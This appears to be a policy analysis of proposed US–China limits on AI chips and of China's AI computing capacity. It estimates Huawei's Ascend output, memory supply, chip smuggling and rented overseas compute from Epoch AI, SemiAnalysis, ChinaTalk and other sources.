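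Enforcement between the two powers would therefore depend on what each could detect and do for itself. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered at declared sites would be easier to strike or destroy if a country tried to break out of the agreement. Chinese and American military planners could reasonably see this vulnerability as a reason not to declare their chips.

Washington's main objection to such limits is that the United States would give up its lead. Bessent says the country must stay ahead because its laboratories offer the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues reply that defence can't always keep up. Someone could use AI to attack computer systems before their owners had repaired them, and biological weapons may stay easier to make than to defend against. They also doubt that a leading developer could quickly use AI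 to solve the safety problem. They accept that this plan might work for a very cautious developer, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

Under the MIRI draft, American companies would keep their existing models and most of the world's chips, but they would have to stop training more capable models. Trump has said he is open to regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The draft would almost certainly fail that test. A narrower agreement that only required each country to declare its largest clusters might pass it.

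Beijing's corresponding worry is that limits would keep China permanently behind. Its public statements about the AI talks are too general to include this objection, but the objection follows from China's position. A ban on better chips and manufacturing would keep SMIC's transistors at about half the density of TSMC's and leave the United States with far more chips for running existing models. The proposers can answer that the same rules would bind American companies, and that China would have an equal vote and could buy American chips.

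Equal rules may not satisfy a country that starts behind. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the main naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels. But the treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of America's battleship tonnage, and Japan withdrew in the 1930s.

Inspection is the last major obstacle. It can take American export officials weeks or months to get permission to visit a Chinese site, while the MIRI draft would require access within 24 hours of the council's decision. American developers would have to show foreign inspectors training code that they keep secret even from one another. The draft would require inspectors' access to be supervised and logged, forbid them to remove data, and allow more limited physical access at sensitive sites.

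Harack and colleagues suggest a less intrusive method. The two countries would install special verification hardware in their data centres and build a separate data centre that both could examine and trust. Computers there could confirm that a training run followed the rules without revealing its code or data to the other government. The researchers think this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. An agreement signed before then would have to either allow much more intrusive inspections or limit things that are easier to check.

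## How much computing power Chinese factories can produce

Any agreement to limit AI chips would have to cover the ones China makes for itself, but Chinese companies don't publish how many they make. Analysts have to estimate the number from the supply of parts, mainly memory. The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's September 2026 model of Huawei, puts the company's output this year at 1.5 million Ascend chips, or about 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's output is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e.

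### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could complete with each source of memory, then converts the chips to H100e by comparing their speeds. At 8-bit precision, the Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.51 H100e. The older 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which has 384 of these chips, at about 300,000 trillion operations a second. Each 910C therefore performs about 781 trillion, or 0.79 times as many as an H100.

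| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably from CXMT | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | | 880,000 |

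The total is 3.8% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

About a third of these chips use foreign memory, but they account for 43% of the computing power because the 910C is the fastest of the three on this measure. Without foreign HBM, Huawei would make about 500,000 H100e this year, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. If it could use only Chinese HBM, it would make 121,000, or about 0.5%.

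Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But the two figures may not be independent, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's reported production target of 750,000 950PRs rather than from a calculation based on memory supply.

Huawei's revenue target is another check, though a weak one. $12 billion spread over 1.5 million chips comes to $8,000 each. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, the 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Huawei may be charging less than Epoch AI assumes, or keeping many chips for its own data centres.

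### The stockpile of foreign memory

Huawei can still make 910Cs because Chinese firms bought large amounts of HBM just before American controls took effect. Washington announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and his colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). They estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total, including earlier shipments and purchases from other suppliers.

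Epoch AI works out what was left at the start of 2026 as follows:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks. At 16 gigabytes each, that is 166 million gigabytes.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Since a fifth of packages fail, these chips used up about 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same packaging losses.
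4. Huawei also used smuggled HBM in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

The result depends heavily on the first two steps. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the leftover memory would be enough for only 150,000 chips, compared with 410,000 if it received 90%. A ten-point change in the packaging yield has the same effect. An error of that size in either estimate would change Huawei's 2026 output by about 100,000 H100e, which is less than 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

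The smuggling figures are even weaker, because Epoch AI inferred them from the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. It treated unusually high sales as smuggled HBM and converted the money to memory at $15 a gigabyte. Patel and colleagues thought this channel had closed by September 2025, though they allowed that there might be others. Some smuggling probably continues, since Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were seeking HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more.

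Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. Huawei would then need about 670,000 more Ascend 950s a year to replace the 910Cs and keep its computing output from falling.

### Output on Chinese HBM alone

For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make using only HBM from Chinese factories. HBM is built from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, so a DRAM maker such as CXMT can shift some of its wafers to HBM if it has the extra equipment. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

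Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as rival Chinese designers take more. It also assumes XMC supplies a tenth as much memory, all to Huawei. It allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, so growth late in 2026 adds little to that year's output. Epoch AI says this delay and its treatment of SemiAnalysis's figures as year-end rates cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

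On these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM grows about eightfold, from 121,000 H100e in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. Nvidia's output grows to nearly 100 million H100e by 2028, so Huawei's stays at around 1% of Nvidia's or less. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much.

The "under 4%" and "about 1%" figures count different things, so the drop between them is not a forecast that Huawei will make less. The first counts chips with any kind of memory in 2026. The second leaves out the stockpile, smuggled HBM and the slower memory in the 950PR, though Huawei will probably keep using at least some of the last two.

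### Why chip performance matters more by 2028

Epoch AI breaks the gap between Nvidia and Huawei into two parts, how much usable HBM each company gets and how much computing power it builds for each gigabyte:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei on Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9× |
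| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

In 2026 most of the gap comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2028 CXMT and XMC should be making far more of it, with fewer faulty stacks. By then Nvidia will have moved to Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to perform about 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second with 256 gigabytes of HBM, or 148 trillion per gigabyte. Huawei's Ascend 960DT will perform 4,000 trillion with 288 gigabytes, or 14 trillion per gigabyte. Nvidia's chip will therefore deliver about ten times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's.

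Memory is still a constraint in 2028, since Nvidia's 11-fold lead in HBM is slightly larger than its ninefold lead in computing power per unit of HBM. But more memory alone would no longer solve most of Huawei's problem, because even with as much HBM as Nvidia, it would produce only a ninth as much computing power.

The 2028 figures depend on Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia has not finished. Early reports put its memory at one terabyte, but newer ones suggest that Nvidia may use as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. With a terabyte in each chip, Nvidia could build only about a quarter as many from the same HBM supply, and the total gap would be closer to 25-fold than 100-fold.

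Huawei could also put less memory in each chip, but it would need more logic dies to get more computing power from each gigabyte, and SMIC would have to make them.

### How many logic dies SMIC can print

Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. Patel and colleagues put its production at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and then to 500,000 by 2030. Morgan Stanley's forecast, as reported by Index.vn, is far lower even though it covers all processes at 12 nm and below. The bank expects 20,000 wafers a month in 2027, 42,000 in 2028 and 50,000 in 2030.

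Huawei needs a small part of this capacity for its 2026 chips. At the defect rate assumed earlier for SMIC, one wafer yields about 62 working Ascend 950 dies, and each chip uses two. If a fifth of packages fail, 1.07 million 950s need about 3,600 wafers a month. Making every die for the 910Cs would take another 4,700, but Huawei has TSMC dies for many of those chips. The total of about 8,300 wafers a month is about 14% of Patel and colleagues' capacity figure for 2026 and less than half of Morgan Stanley's for 2027.

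Analysts disagree about the main bottleneck. The research firm Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* ("Big report on China's AI chips") attributed the 2025 shortage to limited foundry capacity and advanced packaging. Wafer calculations suggest that memory is more likely to limit Huawei, though some of SMIC's capacity goes to phone chips and other companies' AI chips. Beijing's priorities also suggest that memory is the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues note that in trade talks Chinese officials asked Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

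SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. New capacity that opens in mid-2027 would therefore add few finished chips before 2028.

Huawei wants to rely less on SMIC. Patel and colleagues say Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, much of it for factories they believe Huawei owns and runs. Tom's Hardware describes two new plants dedicated to Huawei but says their ownership is unclear.

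### An optimistic case for 2030

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese factories would be starting 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and using 30% of them, or 600,000 a month, for HBM. That is about 18 times the level expected at the end of 2026. Huawei would make only the Ascend 980, which Epoch AI assumed would have 384 gigabytes of memory and perform 16,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second.

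Huawei would then produce between 12 and 18 million H100e in 2030. That is up to 20 times its output this year, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Two million wafers a month looks very optimistic. CXMT runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Two more under construction and one in funding talks could raise its total past 600,000 a month. YMTC, which mainly makes flash storage, plans to use about half of a new 100,000-wafer factory for DRAM. Epoch AI itself mentions estimates of 1.4 million wafers a month for the whole country in 2030. At that level, with everything else unchanged, Huawei's output would be 8 to 13 million H100e.

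ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists Huawei's preliminary specifications for the 980, which match the memory that Epoch AI assumed and exceed its assumed 4-bit speed by 75%. But Epoch AI measures H100e at 8-bit speed, and at 8-bit the 980 would reach 7,200 trillion operations per second, slightly less than the 8,000 trillion implied by the usual two-to-one ratio between 4-bit and 8-bit speeds. The faster 4-bit speed would therefore help inference but not raise the H100e estimate.

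Logic could be the harder limit in this scenario. The 980 should do 8-bit arithmetic about seven times as fast as the 950, but its process is only about 20% denser, so without better circuit designs it would need roughly six times as much silicon. At the yields assumed for SMIC, making the 3 to 4.5 million chips in Epoch AI's case would take about 60,000 to 90,000 wafers a month. That is more than Morgan Stanley expects all of China to produce at 12 nm and below in 2030, but well within SMIC's reported goal. Better yields would reduce the number of wafers needed, but packages this large would probably fail more often.

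### Other estimates of Chinese output

SemiAnalysis puts Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, and Epoch AI puts it at 800,000. Both figures are about four times the American export-control chief's estimate of 200,000, which SemiAnalysis called far too low. But the two models share important data, including SemiAnalysis's forecasts for HBM wafers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

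Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs with eight stacks each, and that Huawei couldn't make a million chips without more foreign HBM. With unlimited HBM, they said, Huawei could have made more than 5 million. They were right that HBM would be scarce, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and half of Huawei's expected 2026 output uses that kind of memory.

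An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued for keeping export controls and said that even if Huawei's AI chip production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would remain below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's figures also show Huawei far behind, but not by that much. By those figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100e, almost four times what Nvidia is making this year.

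Other Chinese companies add a modest amount to Huawei's output. Since Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of the country's AI computing output, all Chinese makers together would produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, or just under 5% of Nvidia's total. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES counts chips rather than computing power. Its *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators this year, 136% more than in 2025. If Huawei ships 1.5 million of them, the other Chinese companies ship about 620,000, with an average of a little over a third of an H100's computing power each.

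The American-led chain also includes companies other than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google AI chips with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, nearly twice what all of China's chipmakers will probably produce in all of 2026.

### A small share of world output and a large share of the Chinese market

Many financial analysts expect China to supply most of its own AI chips within a few years. Bernstein forecast that Chinese companies' share of the home market would rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% by 2027, and that around then the industry's main problem might shift from short supply to weak demand. According to Aigazine, Bernstein expects Chinese production of $91 billion in 2028 and demand of $88 billion.

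Those figures can be right even if Huawei remains far behind Nvidia. Huawei's expected 2026 revenue and output imply a price of about $13,600 per H100e. At that price, $91 billion would buy 6.7 million H100e, or about 7% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. The forecast assumes that Chinese customers will buy far less than American ones, so China could meet all of its own demand and still produce a small fraction of the world's computing power.

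Market share also depends on import restrictions. If Chinese companies bought equal amounts of domestic and foreign computing power and Beijing then blocked every import, Chinese chips' share would rise from 50% to 100% without any factory making an extra chip. Shares measured in money can also overstate how much computing power domestic suppliers provide, because a dollar probably buys much less speed in a 950DT than in an Nvidia B300.

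Morgan Stanley's forecasts assume a much smaller market than Bernstein's. The bank expected Chinese demand to reach $67 billion by 2030, with local suppliers meeting 76% of it. Morgan Stanley's *China's AI Accelerators* raises that share to 86%. GMT8 Press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs* reports that the bank expects supply to be enough for "core sovereignty needs" around 2028, which is an easier target than meeting everything Chinese companies would like to buy.

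Bernstein and Epoch AI still disagree about output. In Epoch AI's model, Chinese HBM is enough for just under a million H100e from Huawei in 2028, and perhaps 1.5 million from all Chinese designers. Bernstein's $91 billion implies more than four times that, unless prices rise sharply. Chinese companies could make up some of the difference with slower memory, as Huawei does now. But a forecast based mainly on growing 7 nm capacity will be too high if the chips lack fast memory. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* also describes China's access to HBM, advanced logic and packaging as severely constrained, and says the gap between demand and supply is widening.

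### Production since September

CXMT has begun to make better HBM, but only in small quantities. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was producing HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips. In late October, two people told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One said limited production would start within two months and that the memory performed more like the older HBM3 in tests.

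A month later, Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production there. Epoch AI assumes in its model that XMC is already contributing. CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of the year, with capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant's capacity matches SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026. If it is a finished stack, the plant could supply enough HBM for only about 90,000 of the smaller 950DTs a year, before packaging losses.

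The 950DT also seems to be late. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a summary of brokers' research from 30 November, says Huawei will supply it at scale only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that production capacity, rather than demand, is limiting supply. If all 320,000 were delayed until 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 720,000 H100e, or 3.1% of Nvidia's. The summary also says the 950PR is already in volume production and its target of 750,000 is unchanged.

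Prices also suggest a shortage. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers had raised prices by 20% to 50% as the cost of memory made it harder to expand production.

Some of Huawei's earlier chips are in use at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images, company statements and other evidence that the site holds 910Bs and 910Cs totalling about 81,000 H100e. That is 7% of the computing power at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

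### Which assumptions could change the result

HBM yields matter little for 2026, because Chinese HBM goes into only 240,000 chips. If CXMT and XMC got twice as many good stacks from each wafer, Huawei could make another 121,000 H100e, which would raise its output as a percentage of Nvidia's by half a percentage point. Yields matter much more by 2028, because the forecast of about a million H100e depends entirely on Chinese HBM, but doubling that output would still bring Huawei to only about 2% of Nvidia's.

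CXMT may also have little commercial reason to make HBM quickly. Memory prices are so high that it earned a gross margin of about 85% on its main business in the first half of 2026. Moving wafers to HBM would leave it with less ordinary DRAM to sell, and most of the HBM would currently be unusable. Its share prospectus doesn't list an HBM project. But Beijing can push it to prioritize Chinese chip designers. A state chip fund has invested $2 billion in the company, according to Patel and colleagues.

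Using slower memory could raise the totals sooner. Doubling production of Huawei's 950PR, which uses such memory, would add 379,000 H100e and need only about 2,500 more SMIC wafers a month. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would keep using slower memory after the 950PR. The revised roadmap makes that less certain, because the 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth, though Huawei hasn't said what kind of memory the 960PR uses. Chips with slower memory would mostly help with inference, so they would add less training capacity than their H100e total suggests.

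The type of memory in today's 950PR is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware says a Huawei card built on the chip carries 112 gigabytes of HBM, and Huawei calls the memory its own version of HBM. If it were true HBM from Chinese factories, rather than something close to LPDDR, China would be making several times as much HBM as Epoch AI estimates. That seems unlikely, because CXMT is only starting limited production and Chinese designers are paying smugglers' prices for foreign HBM.

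Raising the packaging yield from 80% to 90% would let Huawei make an eighth more of every Ascend model from the same parts. If Huawei did this in 2026, doubled production of the 950PR and got twice as much Chinese HBM, it would make about 1.55 million H100e, or roughly 7% of Nvidia's output.

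## How much computing power Chinese developers can reach in total

Chinese developers can use far more computing power than Huawei produces in a year, because they also have chips from earlier years, Nvidia chips they imported legally, smuggled chips, and chips they rent in other countries. The main public estimates of the total are about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in early 2026 and 4.6 million by October. These estimates are very uncertain because outsiders can only guess the number of chips that enter China illegally and the number that Chinese companies rent abroad.

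### A ledger for early 2026

The most complete public count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), adds up chips from four sources.

| Source | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia and AMD sales |
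| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation based on reported cases, through 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on reported clusters, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The estimate for legal imports is the most certain, because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. These imports include about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e because each does arithmetic at 15% of an H100's speed. Among the Chinese-made chips, Huawei's account for about 701,000 H100e, followed by those of Alibaba's T-Head at about 70,000.

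Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, a much smaller share than ChinaTalk's total would suggest. That is about 1 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million. Epoch AI left out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers. ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei alone come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world total, so the two counts roughly agree where they cover the same chips. This agreement is weak evidence that the counts are right, though, because ChinaTalk took most of those figures from Epoch AI.

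### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e reached China illegally through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of the compute inside China.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of the computing power smuggled into China. The first starts from the roughly 280,000 H100e alleged in indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each probably handles, which gives about 700,000 H100e.

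The result depends most on the assumed detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its 25% estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The first calculation's result changes eightfold across that range. The two calculations also use some of the same cases, so their rough agreement only modestly supports the result.

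ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is lower partly because ChinaTalk assumed that fewer of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Blackwells made up about half of them. ChinaTalk's estimate for that year rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after a single American criminal case became public, so another large case could change it again.

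Trade records are consistent with large-scale smuggling but don't narrow Epoch AI's range much. In a September 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. In the largest criminal case on Epoch AI's list, $2.5 billion of hardware amounted to about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e. But trading partners' records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and the gap may include goods other than AI chips.

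In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a newer, higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, based on data collected by their research firm, SemiAnalysis. At the earlier figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. Blackwells do more arithmetic per watt, so a mix of H100s and Blackwells would come to more than 1.2 million H100e. Chips that arrived in 2026 could account for some of the difference from Epoch AI's median.

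### Chips rented abroad

Renting lets Chinese developers use chips that they can't legally buy. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The deal gave Tencent about as much computing power as Chinese companies had gained from all their purchases of the A800, an older chip that Nvidia made for China.

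Few people know how many such deals exist. In June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) pointed out that American cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or report them to the government. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, could therefore only set very wide bounds. She started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted the chips that belonged to China, to companies without cloud businesses, or to data centres serving the leading American developers. That left about 9 million available to rent, which is an upper limit on what Chinese customers could use rather than evidence of what they do use. Known deals came to about 670,000 H100e, which King thought was closer to the actual total.

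ChinaTalk's April estimate of 1.03 million rented H100e was probably too high at the time. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model to estimate that rented clusters suitable for frontier training totaled about 1.2 million H100e. It also estimated that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. If both figures are right, Chinese companies were renting only about 500,000 H100e in such clusters at the start of the year. The April estimate probably included large projects that were not yet running.

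ChinaTalk also changed its view of whether rented chips are useful for large training runs. In April it said that network delays would probably prevent Chinese developers from using them this way. A reader objected that this delay hardly matters for training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle. The objection seems right, because chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. By November ChinaTalk counted rented clusters as a third of the compute that Chinese developers could use for frontier training. It cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips for six leading models. Those developers must have rented or smuggled the chips.

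### Estimating compute from demand

The day after its chip count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate based on how much compute China's AI services seemed to need. It arrived at almost the same total in four steps:

1. Chatbots, business customers, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so these services need about 431,000 H100e.
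3. Training needs another 128,000, which brings the total to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of China's whole stock is working at any moment, so the stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or about 2.8 million H100e.

A different colleague wrote each estimate, and the two compared results only after finishing. The estimates are therefore independent, but their agreement is still weak evidence, because the last step divides by 20%, which multiplies everything before it by five. ChinaTalk thought the 20% could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, which alone would put the answer anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Almost any plausible count of chips would fall in that range.

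The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for users or for the next training run. On average, only about 237,000 chips are working on inference and 34,000 on training at any moment. If these are 20% of the stock, the total is about 1.4 million, half of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. To get ChinaTalk's figure, the 20% has to mean the share of chips that companies have put into service, whether busy or idle. That would leave four out of five Chinese chips in transit, in storage or not yet set up, which is hard to believe during a shortage.

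### What 2026 added

Both ChinaTalk estimates describe China's position around the start of the year. Since then Chinese factories have produced a great many chips, while few H200s have arrived. Combining the best available figure for each source gives a rough total for the end of 2026:

| Source | Early 2026 (H100e) | Added during 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 900,000 | About 1.1 million | 2.0 million |
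| Legal imports | 460,000 | Probably less than 90,000 | About 500,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Unknown | At least 660,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | About 500,000 | About 700,000 | 1.2 million |
| Total | About 2.5 million | At least 1.8 million | About 4.4 million |

The Institute for Progress reached a similar total in October. According to ServerNews, the institute estimated China's accessible compute at 4.6 million H100e, including about a million rented abroad, and expected 8.8 million in 2027. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that the institute puts remote access at a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute attributes another fifth to smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. That would be about 900,000 of the 4.6 million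 H100e, which is plausible if smuggling continued this year.

ChinaTalk's November model implies a higher total of about 6 million H100e, if rented compute is about 1.2 million H100e and makes up roughly a fifth of the total, as the model estimates. The institute's figure fits the separate estimates for each source of compute better, but both totals are well within the uncertainty about smuggling and rentals.

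### The forecast that relied on H200 imports

Early in 2026, Erich Grunewald, who had co-written an estimate of chip smuggling for CNAS, forecast where China would get its new compute that year. He expected about 60% to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Huawei, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally outside China. He left out rented chips because renting doesn't transfer ownership.

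He put the total at 320,000 Nvidia B300s or their equivalent, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, the central forecast is 800,000 H100e. H200s would provide 480,000 of that and Huawei 200,000.

The sources of computing power turned out very differently from the forecast. Nvidia's licensed sales through late October would cover at most 89,000 H200s, and not all of those reached the mainland. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still called H200 shipments highly uncertain and expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market this year. Huawei's expected 880,000 H100e is more than four times the forecast, partly because half of its chips use slower memory.

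Yet the forecast for the total holds up fairly well. Chinese factories' output alone, at 1.1 million H100e, is above the central estimate but within the range, because Huawei's unexpected output more than made up for the missing H200s. The forecast's error about where the chips would come from still matters for policy, because someone who believed the forecast would have thought that Washington could cut off most of China's new supply by stopping H200 licences.

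Grunewald could base his estimate on a published American limit on H200 exports, but Beijing published no limit on imports, and its decisions turned out to matter more. He underestimated H200 sales if the reported 600,000 chips in Hong Kong count as Chinese purchases, but overestimated them several times over if only chips that Chinese developers can use count.

### Why the totals disagree

Two correct estimates of a country's computing power can differ severalfold because one counts every chip the country has accumulated and the other counts only the chips added in one year. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is what it will make in 2026, so comparing it with the world's stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 makes little sense. A stock also shrinks as chips fail or become too old to be worth running, but ChinaTalk did not subtract burned-out chips from its estimate.

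China's share of world compute also depends on whether one measures ownership or access. China had about a twentieth of world compute at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count of ownership, and about a seventh by ChinaTalk's count of access. Only the second figure includes the compute a Chinese company uses to train a model in Johor.

Estimates of China's share also depend on which chips researchers count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15% of the total performance in its dataset, three times China's share in Epoch AI's ownership count. The dataset covers known supercomputers, not all chips sold, so it can overstate the share of a country whose large systems are easier to find. Some chips that have been sold may not be running yet. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI essay, assumes about three months between sale and operation, which reduces the 20 million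 H100e sold by the end of 2025 to about 16 million in use.

Chinese statistics use another unit, the exaflop, which is a million trillion operations a second. Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a Bulgarian report, puts China's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, but only 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit calculations, which are about twice as fast on an H100. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a nearly identical forecast for this year from the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. Neither report specifies which calculations it counts, so the Chinese figures can't be used to tell which of the other estimates is closest.

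All the H100e totals also rely on peak speed. This probably overstates the Ascend's usefulness and understates that of the H20, which may be better than an H100 for serving models, according to ChinaTalk. Correcting for this would probably lower the estimate of China's effective training compute and raise the estimate of its inference compute.

Adding estimates from different researchers can count the same chip twice. Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations includes about 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) that seem to be missing from data centres in Malaysia. If some of them are still there and serving Chinese customers, they should be counted as rented chips, and another researcher may already have counted them that way. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem, because a chip that an American company owns and rents to ByteDance can appear in both countries' totals.

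### What the November rule could remove

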